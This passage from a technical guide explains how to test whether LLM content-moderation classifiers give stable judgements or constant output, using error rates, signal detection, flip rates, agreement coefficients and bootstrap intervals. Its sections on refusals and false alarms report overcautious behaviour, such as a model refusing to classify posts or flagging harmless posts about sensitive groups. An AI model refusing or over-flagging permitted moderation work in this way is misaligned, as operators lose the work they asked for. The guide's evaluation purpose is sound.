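| BeaverTails | 66% | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| XSTest | 97% | 100% | 9% | 84% |
| Ethics | 100% | 100% | 3% | 21% |
| WildGuard | 68% | 79% | 6% | 69% |
| Aegis | 83% | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| ToxiChat | 86% | 84% | 2% | 34% |
| ToxiGen | 94% | 99% | 1% | 28% |

Llama-3.1-8B's labels did vary on ToxiChat, where it left about 15% of items unflagged. But it flagged benign items slightly more often than harmful ones, so the variation did not reflect how harmful the items were. A tester who only checked for a flag rate of exactly 100% would have missed this problem.

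Whether a model seems to be giving a constant output or a stable judgement can depend heavily on the posts. OLMo-2-7B almost always answered "do not flag" on BeaverTails, yet it separated the two classes well on XSTest. One of its misses on ToxiGen was a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is plainly exclusionary but contains no slur.

Llama models do not always flag everything. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B further trained in step-by-step reasoning, had a false-alarm rate of 0.17 and a miss rate of 0.21 on Hu's items. With a different prompt and different posts, *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that the slightly older Llama-3-8B identified 91% of hateful texts, and that 95% of the texts it flagged as hateful were hateful. "Constant output" therefore describes a model's behavior with a particular prompt on a particular set of posts.

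### The offset model

A simple model could explain how an output can be constant across seeds and still change with the prompt. It is a way of thinking about the margin, and nobody has shown that it describes what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose the margin is the sum of two parts:

m = b + s

Here b is an offset that the prompt sets equally for all posts, and it includes any bias toward the letter A or the word "flag". The signal s depends on the post and is higher for posts the model treats as more harmful. If the signal runs from −3 for the mildest post to +3 for the worst and the offset is +5, every margin lies between 2 and 8 and the model flags everything. In general, the output is constant when the offset is too large for any post's signal to cancel.

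The seed cannot change these labels under greedy decoding. Sampling at T = 1 is a harder test. The post with a margin of 2 has a 0.88 chance of being flagged, so two runs would disagree on it 21% of the time. For the output to stay constant even at T = 1, the offset must be well beyond the range of the signal.

A new wording or a new order of the options can change the offset. If the offset falls from +5 to +1, the margins run from −2 to 4 and the model stops flagging the mildest posts, which shows that it could already rank the posts. This would fit Hu's results on Ethics, where swapping the option letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 1.00 to 0.42 and raised its miss rate only from 0.00 to 0.17.

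A pure change of offset can't raise or lower both error rates at once. Hu's paraphrase and letter swap together give 24 comparisons with the original prompt, and in 22 of them the two error rates moved in opposite directions or at least one did not change. If new prompts only reshuffled the margins, the two rates would rise or fall together far more often.

The clearest exception is Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard, where the swap cut the false-alarm rate from 0.68 to 0.36 and the miss rate from 0.21 to 0.12. A change of offset can't lower both rates, so the new order must have raised some margins and lowered others, mostly in the right direction. The prompt can therefore affect the signal as well as the offset.

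#### Measuring the two parts

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, has a measure for each part. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. With H for the share of harmful items flagged, F for the share of benign items flagged, and z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the formulas are:

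d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measures how well the model separates the classes. The second, the criterion c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it flags an item, so a low c corresponds to a high offset.

In Hu's prompt test, OLMo-2-7B flagged 3% of benign and 20% of harmful Ethics items with the original option letters, and 73% and 98% after the letters were swapped. Its d′ rose from 1.0 to 1.4, but sampling error could produce that difference with about 100 items of each kind. Its criterion went from 1.36 to −1.33. These values are nearly equal and opposite, as one would expect if the model merely preferred option B and had no general tendency to avoid flagging these items.

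Gupta and Tanwisuth's own results support this. They gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. All 13 models had a lower criterion for refusing under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts. Making the prompts more explicit and adding a default for doubtful cases lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). However, these prompts deliberately changed the instructions, so the results show what a prompt can change but not how much a paraphrase would change it. The labels are also noisy. The automatic judge's categories matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 responses.

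*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tests the offset model more directly. Guo and Yuan gave five models of eight or nine billion parameters a few labelled examples followed by a new text, and tried 20 pairs of label words on sentiment and safety tasks. In one part of the study, 45 of 86 conditions had collapsed onto one label. Subtracting the test batch's average margin from every margin restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45, but this was nearly guaranteed because centring usually leaves about half the margins on each side of zero. The recovery of accuracy in 36 of the 45 is better evidence, because it shows that the margins had ranked the texts usefully even though the label was constant. In the other nine, the centred margins carried no information about the text. The offset model allows for both cases, but the language model had a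 judgement to recover only in those 36 conditions.

### Checking a model

The first step is to compute the flag rate on a balanced set of posts, separately for each wording. Guo and Yuan define collapse as giving one label to at least 80% of a balanced set with an accuracy of at most 60%. They reserve "hard collapse" for models that give one label to at least 95% of the set, with an accuracy of at most 55%, under every condition they tried. These cut-offs are conventions, but moving any one of them by 5 percentage points reclassified at most 7% of their conditions. Both definitions include accuracy because a model with a lopsided flag rate may still tell many of the posts apart.

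A flag rate means little unless we know how many of the posts are harmful. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the annotated material, ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. Verdicts rarely changed across five runs per conversation. The two low rates could mean that the models label almost everything safe regardless of content, or that they correctly judged harmless conversations to be safe. Llama Guard 3's rate is high because about 90% of its flags fell into its category for specialised advice, which therapists give all the time.

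The two error rates on a balanced set of posts usually show whether a model is making stable judgements or just giving a constant output, provided the test uses the operator's own policy. Otherwise, the test can miss a model that judges consistently but applies a different rule from the one in the prompt. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models did well on the original labels of moderation benchmarks but made mostly false alarms when the researchers applied one specific criterion.

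#### Posts with an obvious answer

Control posts with an obvious answer help explain a high false-alarm rate. A tester can write 20 posts that no policy would forbid, such as a bread recipe or a bus timetable, and 20 explicit threats and slurs that the policy clearly covers. If a model flags the bus timetable, its output is constant in the strict sense. If it clears the timetable but flags nearly all the benign benchmark posts, it is probably reacting to something those posts have in common.

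Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, found this kind of reaction in two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral. Both tended to call harmless statements hateful on two datasets whose benign examples mention sensitive groups or topics, such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of Black women. They did so much less on a third dataset, whose benign examples don't. In the offset model's terms, the posts themselves contained a strong but misleading signal, so changing the offset would be the wrong repair. The prompt still made a difference. On one dataset, Mixtral flagged too much with every question format, but its recall exceeded its precision by anywhere from 20 to 50 percentage points depending on the format.

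Twenty controls of each kind are enough to show whether a model gives every post the same label, but too few to estimate a small error rate. If a model flags none of 20 benign posts, its true false-alarm rate on such posts could still be as high as 14%. The Bluesky researchers used 1,000 posts from verified organisations. Four models reached an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated posts, and none of the four flagged any of the 1,000 posts under the full policy. Those models also caught at least 96% of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had moderated, so they were not giving every post the same label.

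#### The swap and the margins

Swapping the order of the labels shows how much of a constant output comes from the answer's position. If "flag" is option A and the model flags everything, it may be choosing A every time. After the swap, such a model would flag nothing, while one biased toward flagging itself would keep flagging. On Ethics, Llama-3.1-8B flagged fewer items after the swap but still more than half, which suggests a bias toward option A as well as a general tendency to flag.

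If the provider returns the probabilities, the margins give the most information. The tester should check their average, their spread and how well they rank the posts. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post has a higher margin than a randomly chosen benign one. If every post gets the label "flag", an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the margins still separate harmful posts from benign ones well, but a large offset puts them all on the "flag" side. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the margins rank the posts no better than chance.

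AUC values below 0.5 also occur. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the labels alone carried almost no information. The margins, averaged over both orders of the options, still ranked the texts, though sometimes in reverse. On newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B's margins had an AUC of about 0.24, so it usually scored the human-written article as more AI-like than the generated one. Shifting an offset can't correct this because it doesn't change the ranking.

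Before using the margins, the tester should check that the two labels together account for most of the probability. Laubrock left out of the main statistical comparisons any condition where the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability, since the model would then usually have written something else. Laubrock also counted each answer both with and without a leading space.

Averaging the margin over a balanced set of real posts is a safer way to measure the offset than sending the prompt with an empty post. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's built-in preference for each label from such content-free inputs, but the estimate may be poor. When Guo and Yuan corrected the margins with a method of this kind, they repaired only 16 of their 45 collapsed conditions.

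High confidence isn't evidence of judgement either. On harmful items, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.03 on average, because it flagged nearly all of them and was nearly always right. On benign items, the gap was 0.73. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest overall gap but the highest miss rate, so a calibration score averaged over all posts would have hidden its main fault.

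#### Refusals and parser defaults

Refusals can also produce a constant output when the parser assigns them a default label. If a model refuses every request, a default of "do not flag" makes it look perfectly repeatable and free of false alarms, while a default of "flag" gives it the same output as model A. Counting the labels assigned by default reveals the problem.

*Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (Prome, Tamiti and Barua, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B mostly refused to classify posts when given a basic prompt. Its weighted F1 on a roughly balanced Bengali dataset was 34%, about what it would have scored by giving every post the same label.

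Researchers handle such refusals in different ways, and each can affect the diagnosis. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) left answers without a recognisable label out of its scores. These were only 0.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on hate speech, too few to matter much, but they reached 12.9% on a news-sorting task. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Mistral 7B refused so often that the researchers forced it to answer in a fixed format. This guarantees a label for every post, but a model that would have refused must now choose one of the permitted words, and it may choose the same one each time without judging the post.

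Partial refusals are harder to spot. If a model refuses mainly when a post is full of slurs, and the operator counts refusals as flags, the recorded labels will separate many harmful posts from benign ones, but they will miss a polite threat and wrongly flag a victim who quotes the abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies requests to rewrite hateful text in neutral language, counts a refusal as an error whenever the instruction is acceptable, however toxic the text. The same rule suits moderation, where toxic posts are normal input. The tester should compute the error rates once with refusals as a separate category and once as the live system would treat them. If the separation between harmful and benign posts largely disappears in the first calculation, it came from the refusals.

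### A constant that changes with the wording

Some outputs are constant within each wording but differ between wordings. Suppose model D flags all 200 posts under one wording and none under another. Its labels never change between seeds, its accuracy is 50% under both wordings, and the posts have no influence on its labels. If the tester pools the two wordings, D's flag rate is 50%, the same as model B's, and its flip rate over all runs makes it look like a model that judges individual posts inconsistently.

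A tester can easily tell the two faults apart by breaking the results down by wording. Model B's labels change in both directions, and as often between seeds as between wordings, while Model D's labels change only between wordings and always in the same direction.

The nearest documented case of a constant output in moderation is OLMo-2-7B on Ethics. Swapping the answer letters raised its flag rate from about 11% to about 85% of the items. At least 70% of the benign items and 78% of the harmful ones must have changed label, but balanced accuracy only rose from 58% to 63%. Similarly, in Laubrock's study of authorship, the base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none of them in the other.

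Changing the label words or examples can have the same effect. In Guo and Yuan's study, Qwen3.5-9B-Base answered "unsafe" to at least 97% of XSTest prompts in every condition with four or more examples. But when the label words were "clean" and "toxic", it answered "clean" 46% of the time in the condition they report for all models. Another model they tested, iLLaDA, leaned towards "safe" without examples and switched to a constant "unsafe" when given some, although the examples included both labels.

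Stating in the prompt how common each answer is can also move the offset. Laubrock told the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. A judge who used this information perfectly would raise every margin by 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16, when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%. The margins of the base models moved by less than this, and those of most models with further training moved by more. Telling a moderation model that most posts are harmless may therefore change a constant "flag" into a constant "do not flag" without helping the model tell one post from another.

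## Calculating flips, agreement and their uncertainty

A test produces a table of labels with a row for each post and a column for each run. Testers summarize this table as a single number in several ways, and the results might all be called "consistency". Some get worse simply because the tester did more runs. Others become unreliable when a model gives nearly every post the same label.

### Flip rate, pairwise disagreement and majority share

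Suppose a post has R labels, of which k are "flag". The last three columns show the expected values for a post that the model flags with probability 0.9.

| Measure | Value for one post | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 1 if any two labels differ, otherwise 0 | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 2k(R − k) / (R(R − 1)) | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Majority share | The larger of k and R − k, divided by R | 91% | 90% | 90% |

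The flip rate grows with the number of runs, as the borderline post showed, so it means little unless the number of runs is reported with it. For R independent runs, it equals 1 − p^R − (1 − p)^R, where p is the probability of a flag. As R increases, this approaches 100% for any post whose p isn't 0 or 1. In Larsen's refusal test, Qwen 3 8B's flip rate was at most 18.6% across five seeds at any single temperature, but 27.7% across all 20 runs. Part of the increase comes from mixing four temperatures, but more runs at one temperature would also have raised the rate.

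Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of runs that gave the post different labels. It estimates how often a second run would label the post differently from the first. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't change it on average, so it is the better choice for comparing tests with different numbers of runs.

The majority share, which Larsen uses as a stability index, is easy to understand but depends on the number of runs. For a post that is equally likely to get either label, it averages 75% over two runs, 69% over five and 59% over 20. Larsen calls a request unstable if the share is below 80%, meaning that at least five of the 20 runs gave a label other than the most common one. With only five runs, the same cut-off would require at least two such labels.

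### Net and gross change

Equal numbers of gained and lost flags leave the flag rate unchanged, as with the ten reversed decisions in the earlier example. The net change (gains minus losses) determines how much the review team's workload changes. The gross change (gains plus losses) is the number of posts whose writers get a different decision, and it is never smaller than the net change.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, using deterministic decoding, and measured changes in both accuracy and the grades of individual answers. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the original wording was within half a percentage point of its accuracy by majority vote over all the wordings. But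 the original grade differed from the majority grade for 16.5% of the questions, and 30.8% of the questions received more than one grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted).

The 30.8% is a flip rate, so it would rise with more paraphrases. The 16.5%, which Faghih and colleagues call the mismatch rate, suits an operator who has already chosen a prompt, because it compares that one wording with the consensus of the alternatives. Neither percentage carries over to moderation, since these paraphrases reworded the question itself. Some may also have changed its meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

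Faghih and colleagues also count how many questions a model gets right under every wording and how many it gets right under at least one. In moderation, the equivalent of the first count is the share of harmful posts that the model catches under every wording. A tester can't work out this share from the miss rates alone.

### Separating the wording from the seed

When the software samples its labels, even the gross change between two wordings includes flips that would have happened anyway. Suppose the model flags a post with probability a under one wording and b under another, and every run uses an independent random draw. A run of the first wording and a run of the second disagree if one flags the post and the other doesn't:

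across = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of the second with probability 2b(1 − b). The average of the two is:

within = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) = a + b − a² − b²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a perfect square:

across − within = a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)²

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, runs of different wordings disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Runs of the same wording disagree with probability 0.18 or 0.42, which averages 0.30. The difference is 0.36, which equals (a − b)². Nearly half of the disagreement between the wordings (0.30 of 0.66) would therefore occur even if the wording stayed the same.

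For the borderline post whose chance of a flag fell from 0.60 to 0.35, the wording adds only 6 points, even though it reversed the more probable label. The figure is the square of the 0.25 shift, and squaring shrinks small shifts. To get the typical size of the shift, a tester can average the squares over all posts and take the square root.

The same measure works at any temperature. Under greedy decoding without numerical noise, a and b can only be 0 or 1, so the square is 1 if the label flipped and 0 if it didn't. Its average over the posts is then the ordinary flip rate between two wordings.

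It also detects changes that cancel out across posts. If a rewording raises the probability of a flag by 0.2 for half of the posts and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the expected flag rate is unchanged, but the average of (a − b)² is 0.04. In general, this average equals the square of the change in the expected flag rate plus the variance of the shifts across posts.

#### Correcting for few runs

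A tester doesn't know a and b and has to estimate them from the shares of runs that flagged the post, written â and b̂. Chance alone makes these shares differ, so (â − b̂)² comes out too large on average. If a and b are both 0.5, five runs of each wording give an average of 0.10 where the true value is zero. With R independent runs per wording, the corrected estimate is:

(â − b̂)² − â(1 − â)/(R − 1) − b̂(1 − b̂)/(R − 1)

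If one wording flags a post in four of five runs and the other in two of five, the uncorrected squared difference between their flag rates is 0.16. Subtracting the corrections of 0.04 and 0.06 leaves 0.06. Counting pairs of runs gives the same answer. Of the 25 pairs that combine the two wordings, 14 disagree, a rate of 0.56. Pairs within each wording disagree at rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and subtracting the average of these, 0.5, from 0.56 leaves 0.06.

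The estimate for a single post can be negative. The tester should keep negative values when averaging, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias that the correction removes. The formula divides by zero with only one run per wording, so it needs at least two seeds. If both wordings used the same seeds, the tester should count pairs and leave out those that share a seed.

### A small crossed table

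The same arithmetic applies to a crossed design. In this made-up example, a model labels five posts under three wordings, with five independent seeds for each. The wording columns show how many of the five runs flagged the post.

| Post | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Within wordings | Across wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crude religious joke | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
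| Sarcastic insult | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Quoted slur | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Three of the five posts changed label at least once across all 15 runs, so the flip rate is 60%. The joke's label depends entirely on the wording, while the insult's seems to depend only on the seed. On average, two runs with different wordings disagree 35% of the time. Seed variation accounts for 20 percentage points of that disagreement, and wording accounts for the other 15.

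Those 15 points come mainly from wording 2. The difference is 0.24 between wordings 1 and 2 and 0.17 between wordings 2 and 3, but only 0.03 between wordings 1 and 3. A person should reread wording 2 to check whether it still states the same policy.

With more than two wordings, the average of (a − b)² across pairs is twice the variance of the flag probability between wordings. Half of 0.147 gives a variance of about 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so the probability of a flag typically varies by about 27 percentage points around a post's average. A tester who has stored probabilities can calculate (a − b)² directly, without repeated runs or the correction.

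### The Prompt Stability Score

Social scientists have a long tradition of checking whether two people who code the same texts agree. Barrie and colleagues adapted it in the Prompt Stability Score, which they proposed in 2024 and revised in May 2026. They treat each repeated run, or each paraphrase of the prompt, as if it were another human rater, and summarise the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

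α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of labels for the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement between labels picked at random from all items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two labels for the same item agree no more often than labels for different items.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example that fits moderation well. Two observers each make a yes-or-no judgement on ten items and disagree on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.40. Six of their 20 judgements are "yes", so the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is therefore only 0.095, although the observers agree on 60% of the items.

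Alpha is closely linked to the squared differences above. Hughes (2021) shows in *krippendorffsalpha* that, for numerical scores under a standard statistical model, alpha is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. For labels coded 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 when two labels disagree and 0 when they agree, so a high alpha means that the label depends mostly on the post and little on the run or the wording.

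Barrie and colleagues calculated two scores for each of 12 outcomes from six datasets, using up to 500 items per outcome. For the first score, GPT-3.5 labelled the items 30 times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.1. For the second, a separate model, PEGASUS, paraphrased the prompt at 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. Higher temperatures produce looser and eventually garbled paraphrases. The researchers used ten variants at each temperature and left the sentence specifying the answer format unchanged. The two procedures produced about 3.1 million labels in total.

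Most tasks were repeatable with a fixed prompt. The least repeatable was predicting how a voter had voted from a short profile without party or ideology. Rewording the prompt reduced agreement more, and for seven of the 12 outcomes alpha fell quickly below 0.8 or varied widely at fairly low paraphraser temperatures. Two of those seven involved sorting survey answers by the issue that worried the voter most, and agreement on both improved sharply once the researchers removed model outputs in the wrong format. This filtering hardly improved agreement on the short voter profiles. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, was more stable on three of the four worst remaining outcomes but not on those profiles, which probably contain too little information for a consistent answer.

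The 12 outcomes include party and populism in senators' tweets, the tone of news articles, the ideology of manifestos, and stances towards Donald Trump, but no moderation labels. The results are therefore a reason to run the test on a moderation prompt, but they don't estimate what it will find. The test needn't cost much, since the full analysis cost about $158 and a 2% sample costing about $3 recovered the basic pattern for most datasets.

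Barrie and colleagues ran each variant once, so the disagreements in their paraphrase score include variation between runs as well as the effect of wording. The crossed table avoids this limitation. A low paraphrase score is clear evidence about wording only if the score for repeated runs is high. To correct for variation between runs, the tester should subtract the raw disagreements rather than the alphas, because the two alphas may have different values of Dₑ.

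The 0.8 benchmark also comes from work with human coders, and Barrie and colleagues offer it as a rule of thumb. When half the labels are flags, an alpha of 0.8 still means that two runs disagree on 10% of the posts.

### When nearly all the labels are the same

Chance-corrected coefficients fail on constant output. If every run flags every post, there is no observed disagreement and no expected disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0/0. Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, has the same problem:

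κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. Both equal 1 here, so kappa is also 0/0. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note on an online reliability calculator, first stated that alpha would be 1 in such a case and corrected this the following year. A tester should check what the software does in this case, because a constant output looks like an excellent result if the table lists it as 1.

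Now suppose one run flags all 100 posts and another flags 98. They agree on 98% of the posts. The agreement expected by chance is 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02, which is also 0.98, so kappa is 0. Alpha is −0.005. Both coefficients would be undefined if the second run had also flagged every post, but with two labels changed, the labeling looks completely unreliable.

Kappa is 0 whenever one run gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, however often the two runs agree. Llama-3.1-8B flagged every Ethics item under Hu's original prompt, so its agreement with those labels equals the share of items it flagged in each later run. That share was about 95% under the paraphrase and 62% after the letter swap, and kappa is 0 for both.

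Alpha can be low when flags are rare, well before the output is constant. If two runs disagree on 2% of posts, alpha is 0.96 when half of the labels are flags, but 0.49 when only 2% are. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which kappa is negative although the observed agreement is high.

A low alpha alongside high raw agreement can reflect real disagreement about which posts to flag, so the term "paradox" is somewhat misleading. If two runs each flag 2% of the posts and disagree on 2%, half of the first run's flags are missing from the second. Alpha is 0.49 in this case, but the disagreement is easy to miss in a raw agreement of 98%. A low alpha doesn't show whether the cause is many reversals or a lack of variety among the labels.

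A common alternative is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes it as less sensitive to prevalence than kappa, but on a scale that is not comparable with kappa's. AC1 is 0.98 for the runs that flag 100 and 98 posts, but it is also 0.98 in the example where half of the flags disappear. It therefore avoids the odd behaviour of kappa, but it gives a high score to constant output, including a 1 for a model that flags everything.

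*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses AC1 to measure agreement between models. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had an AC1 of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had moderated, and higher values on the other sets. The paper attributes the very high agreement on random posts largely to the many safe posts among them.

For two runs, it is safest to publish the four counts behind every coefficient: the number of posts flagged by both runs, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. In the example these are 98, 2, 0 and 0, which makes it obvious that the output is nearly constant. With more runs, a tester can report the pairwise disagreement and each run's flag rate. *Measuring agreement among several raters* also recommends checking agreement for each category separately, which matters if a platform uses labels such as "threat" and "rude". A tester can add alpha if both labels are reasonably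 common. With reference labels, Youden's J shows whether the model distinguishes harmful posts from benign ones at all, as in the earlier example of three models.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 posts, and rewording the prompt changes 100 labels. That is only 1% of all posts, but it equals half the number originally flagged.

| The 100 changes | Flags afterwards | Changes ÷ all posts | Original flags that remain | Changes ÷ posts flagged by either wording |
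|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lost, 50 gained | 200 | 1% | 75% | 40% |
| 100 lost | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 gained | 300 | 1% | 100% | 33% |

Dividing the number of flips by all posts is right for estimating how many decisions a platform would change in a day. The result is a poor measure of how reliable a flag is, because most of the other 9,900 posts were never likely to get one. To measure reliability, the tester should divide by the posts that at least one wording flagged, or give the share of the original flags that remain when the wording changes.

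The choice of denominator matters in the Bluesky study, where the models flagged only about 4% of the random posts under the full policy. When the researchers added the reasons behind the policy to the short label descriptions, 1% to 2% of the posts lost their flag and did not regain it. About another 1% gained a flag, then lost it when the detailed rules were also added to the prompt. The researchers describe these shifts as limited in scope, which is true relative to all 1,000 posts but not relative to the flagged ones.

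If reference labels exist, harmful and benign posts need separate flip rates. In a sample of 50 harmful and 950 benign posts, ten lost flags would affect 20% of the harmful posts if all ten were on harmful posts, but only about 1% of the benign posts if all ten were on benign ones. The pooled flip rate would be 1% in both cases.

### Intervals for the posts

A different sample of posts would have given a different result, and an interval shows roughly how different. The flip rate is a proportion, since each post either flipped or didn't, so standard interval formulas apply. Larsen uses the Wilson interval. For Gemma 3 12B, 18.4% of the 876 requests flipped at least once in 20 runs, with a 95% interval from 16.0% to 21.1%.

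Averages of pairwise disagreement, the squared difference and alpha call for a bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing from the one the tester has. For a test with 200 posts:

1. Draw 200 posts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each post brings all its labels, from every wording and seed.
2. Recalculate the measure on this new set.
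3. Repeat both steps at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the set contains near copies of a post, the tester should sample them as a group. To compare two models, the tester should draw the same posts for both in each round and record the difference between their results, because the same posts may be hard for both models.

Resampling single labels instead of whole posts makes the bootstrap interval too narrow. With 200 posts and 30 runs there are 6,000 labels, but the 30 labels of one post are mostly the same. A random draw of 6,000 labels with replacement will almost certainly include all 200 posts, so the bootstrap samples all contain the same posts and differ far too little. When the tester draws 200 whole posts with replacement, each sample leaves out about 37% of them, so the interval reflects the uncertainty from having selected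 these particular posts.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested a related shortcut recommended by Krippendorff, which draws from the pooled pairs of labels and ignores which pairs belong to the same item. In their simulations with 100 items, its intervals were meant to contain the true alpha 95% of the time but had a median coverage of 60%. When whole items were drawn instead, coverage was close to 95%, particularly with 200 items. Hughes also found Krippendorff's intervals far too narrow, with 74% coverage instead of 95%.

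The Prompt Stability Score may have a similar weakness. For the paraphrase scores, Barrie and colleagues' main text describes resampling whole items, but their appendix describes code that resamples single labels. Zapf and colleagues tested a different procedure, so their 60% doesn't directly apply here. Anyone who uses the software should still recalculate the interval from whole items.

Zapf and colleagues also deleted up to half of the labels at random, and alpha stayed accurate. This suggests that alpha is still usable when a test loses some calls to a network fault. The result doesn't cover refusals, which tend to fall on particular kinds of posts rather than at random.

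The bootstrap fails when no label changes, because every resample then also has no flips and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If the true flip rate is f, the chance of seeing no flips in 200 independent posts is (1 − f)^200. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 1.5%, so a test with no flips is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. On a platform with a million posts a day, that rate would change 15,000 decisions daily. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of posts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 posts without a flip.

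### Intervals for new wordings

All of these intervals describe uncertainty about how the results would change with other posts under the same wordings. That is enough for an operator who wants to replace one particular prompt with another. A claim that the model is steady under rewording in general also covers untested paraphrases. Testing ten thousand posts under five paraphrases would give very precise estimates for those five, but the added posts would not support the general claim.

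Suppose the flag rate varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even with enough posts to know each wording's flag rate exactly, a 95% interval for the average over all such wordings is about ±6.2 points with five wordings and ±2.3 with 20. This assumes that the wordings are a random sample and that their flag rates are roughly normally distributed.

The no-flips calculation also applies to wordings. If five randomly chosen paraphrases all leave the labels nearly unchanged, up to 45% of possible paraphrases could still change them more than slightly, because five random picks would miss all of those about 5% of the time (0.55^5). With 20 harmless paraphrases, the limit falls to 14%.

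With only a few wordings, the tester can leave out one at a time and see how much the result changes. In the small crossed table, leaving out wording 2 reduces the effect of wording from 0.15 to 0.03. Most of the effect came from that one wording, so a different set of three wordings might have given a very different result.

The kind of paraphrase matters as well as the number. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models judge which conditions an automatic verifier can check, a task unrelated to moderation. GPT-4o was nearly stable when a language model had written the paraphrases. When the researchers instead put neutral template phrases around the same content, GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on 44% of the borderline items and 7% of the clear ones, and was the least stable model in the test. It had been stable on the first set because it gave almost every item the same answer, a pattern that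 the templates disrupted. Even a hundred more model-written paraphrases might never have revealed this instability.

A study can test more wordings without making more calls. The design with 500 posts, six wordings and five seeds takes 15,000 calls, the same number as a design with 250 posts, 30 wordings and two seeds. The second design gives wider intervals for the posts and a noisier estimate for each post, but it provides much better evidence about the effect of a new wording.

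## Reducing the variation and sending uncertain posts to people

An operator whose labels flip too often can change how the software picks a label, combine the results from several prompt wordings, retrain the model, or send uncertain posts to people. All of these can make labels more repeatable, but they don't guarantee that the labels are correct.

### Greedy decoding

Take the borderline post again, which the model flags with probability 0.60.

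| How the software picks the label | Chance of "flag" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 60% | 48% |
| Majority of five draws | 68% | 43% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The 68% is the chance of three, four or five flags in five draws when each draw has a 60% chance of "flag": 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵. Five draws therefore raise the chance of getting "flag" only from 60% to 68%, and it takes about 65 draws for the majority to be "flag" 95% of the time. For a one-token label, greedy decoding gives the most likely label in a single call. Voting makes more sense for a model that reasons first, because its greedy chain may end in a label that most sampled chains don't reach.

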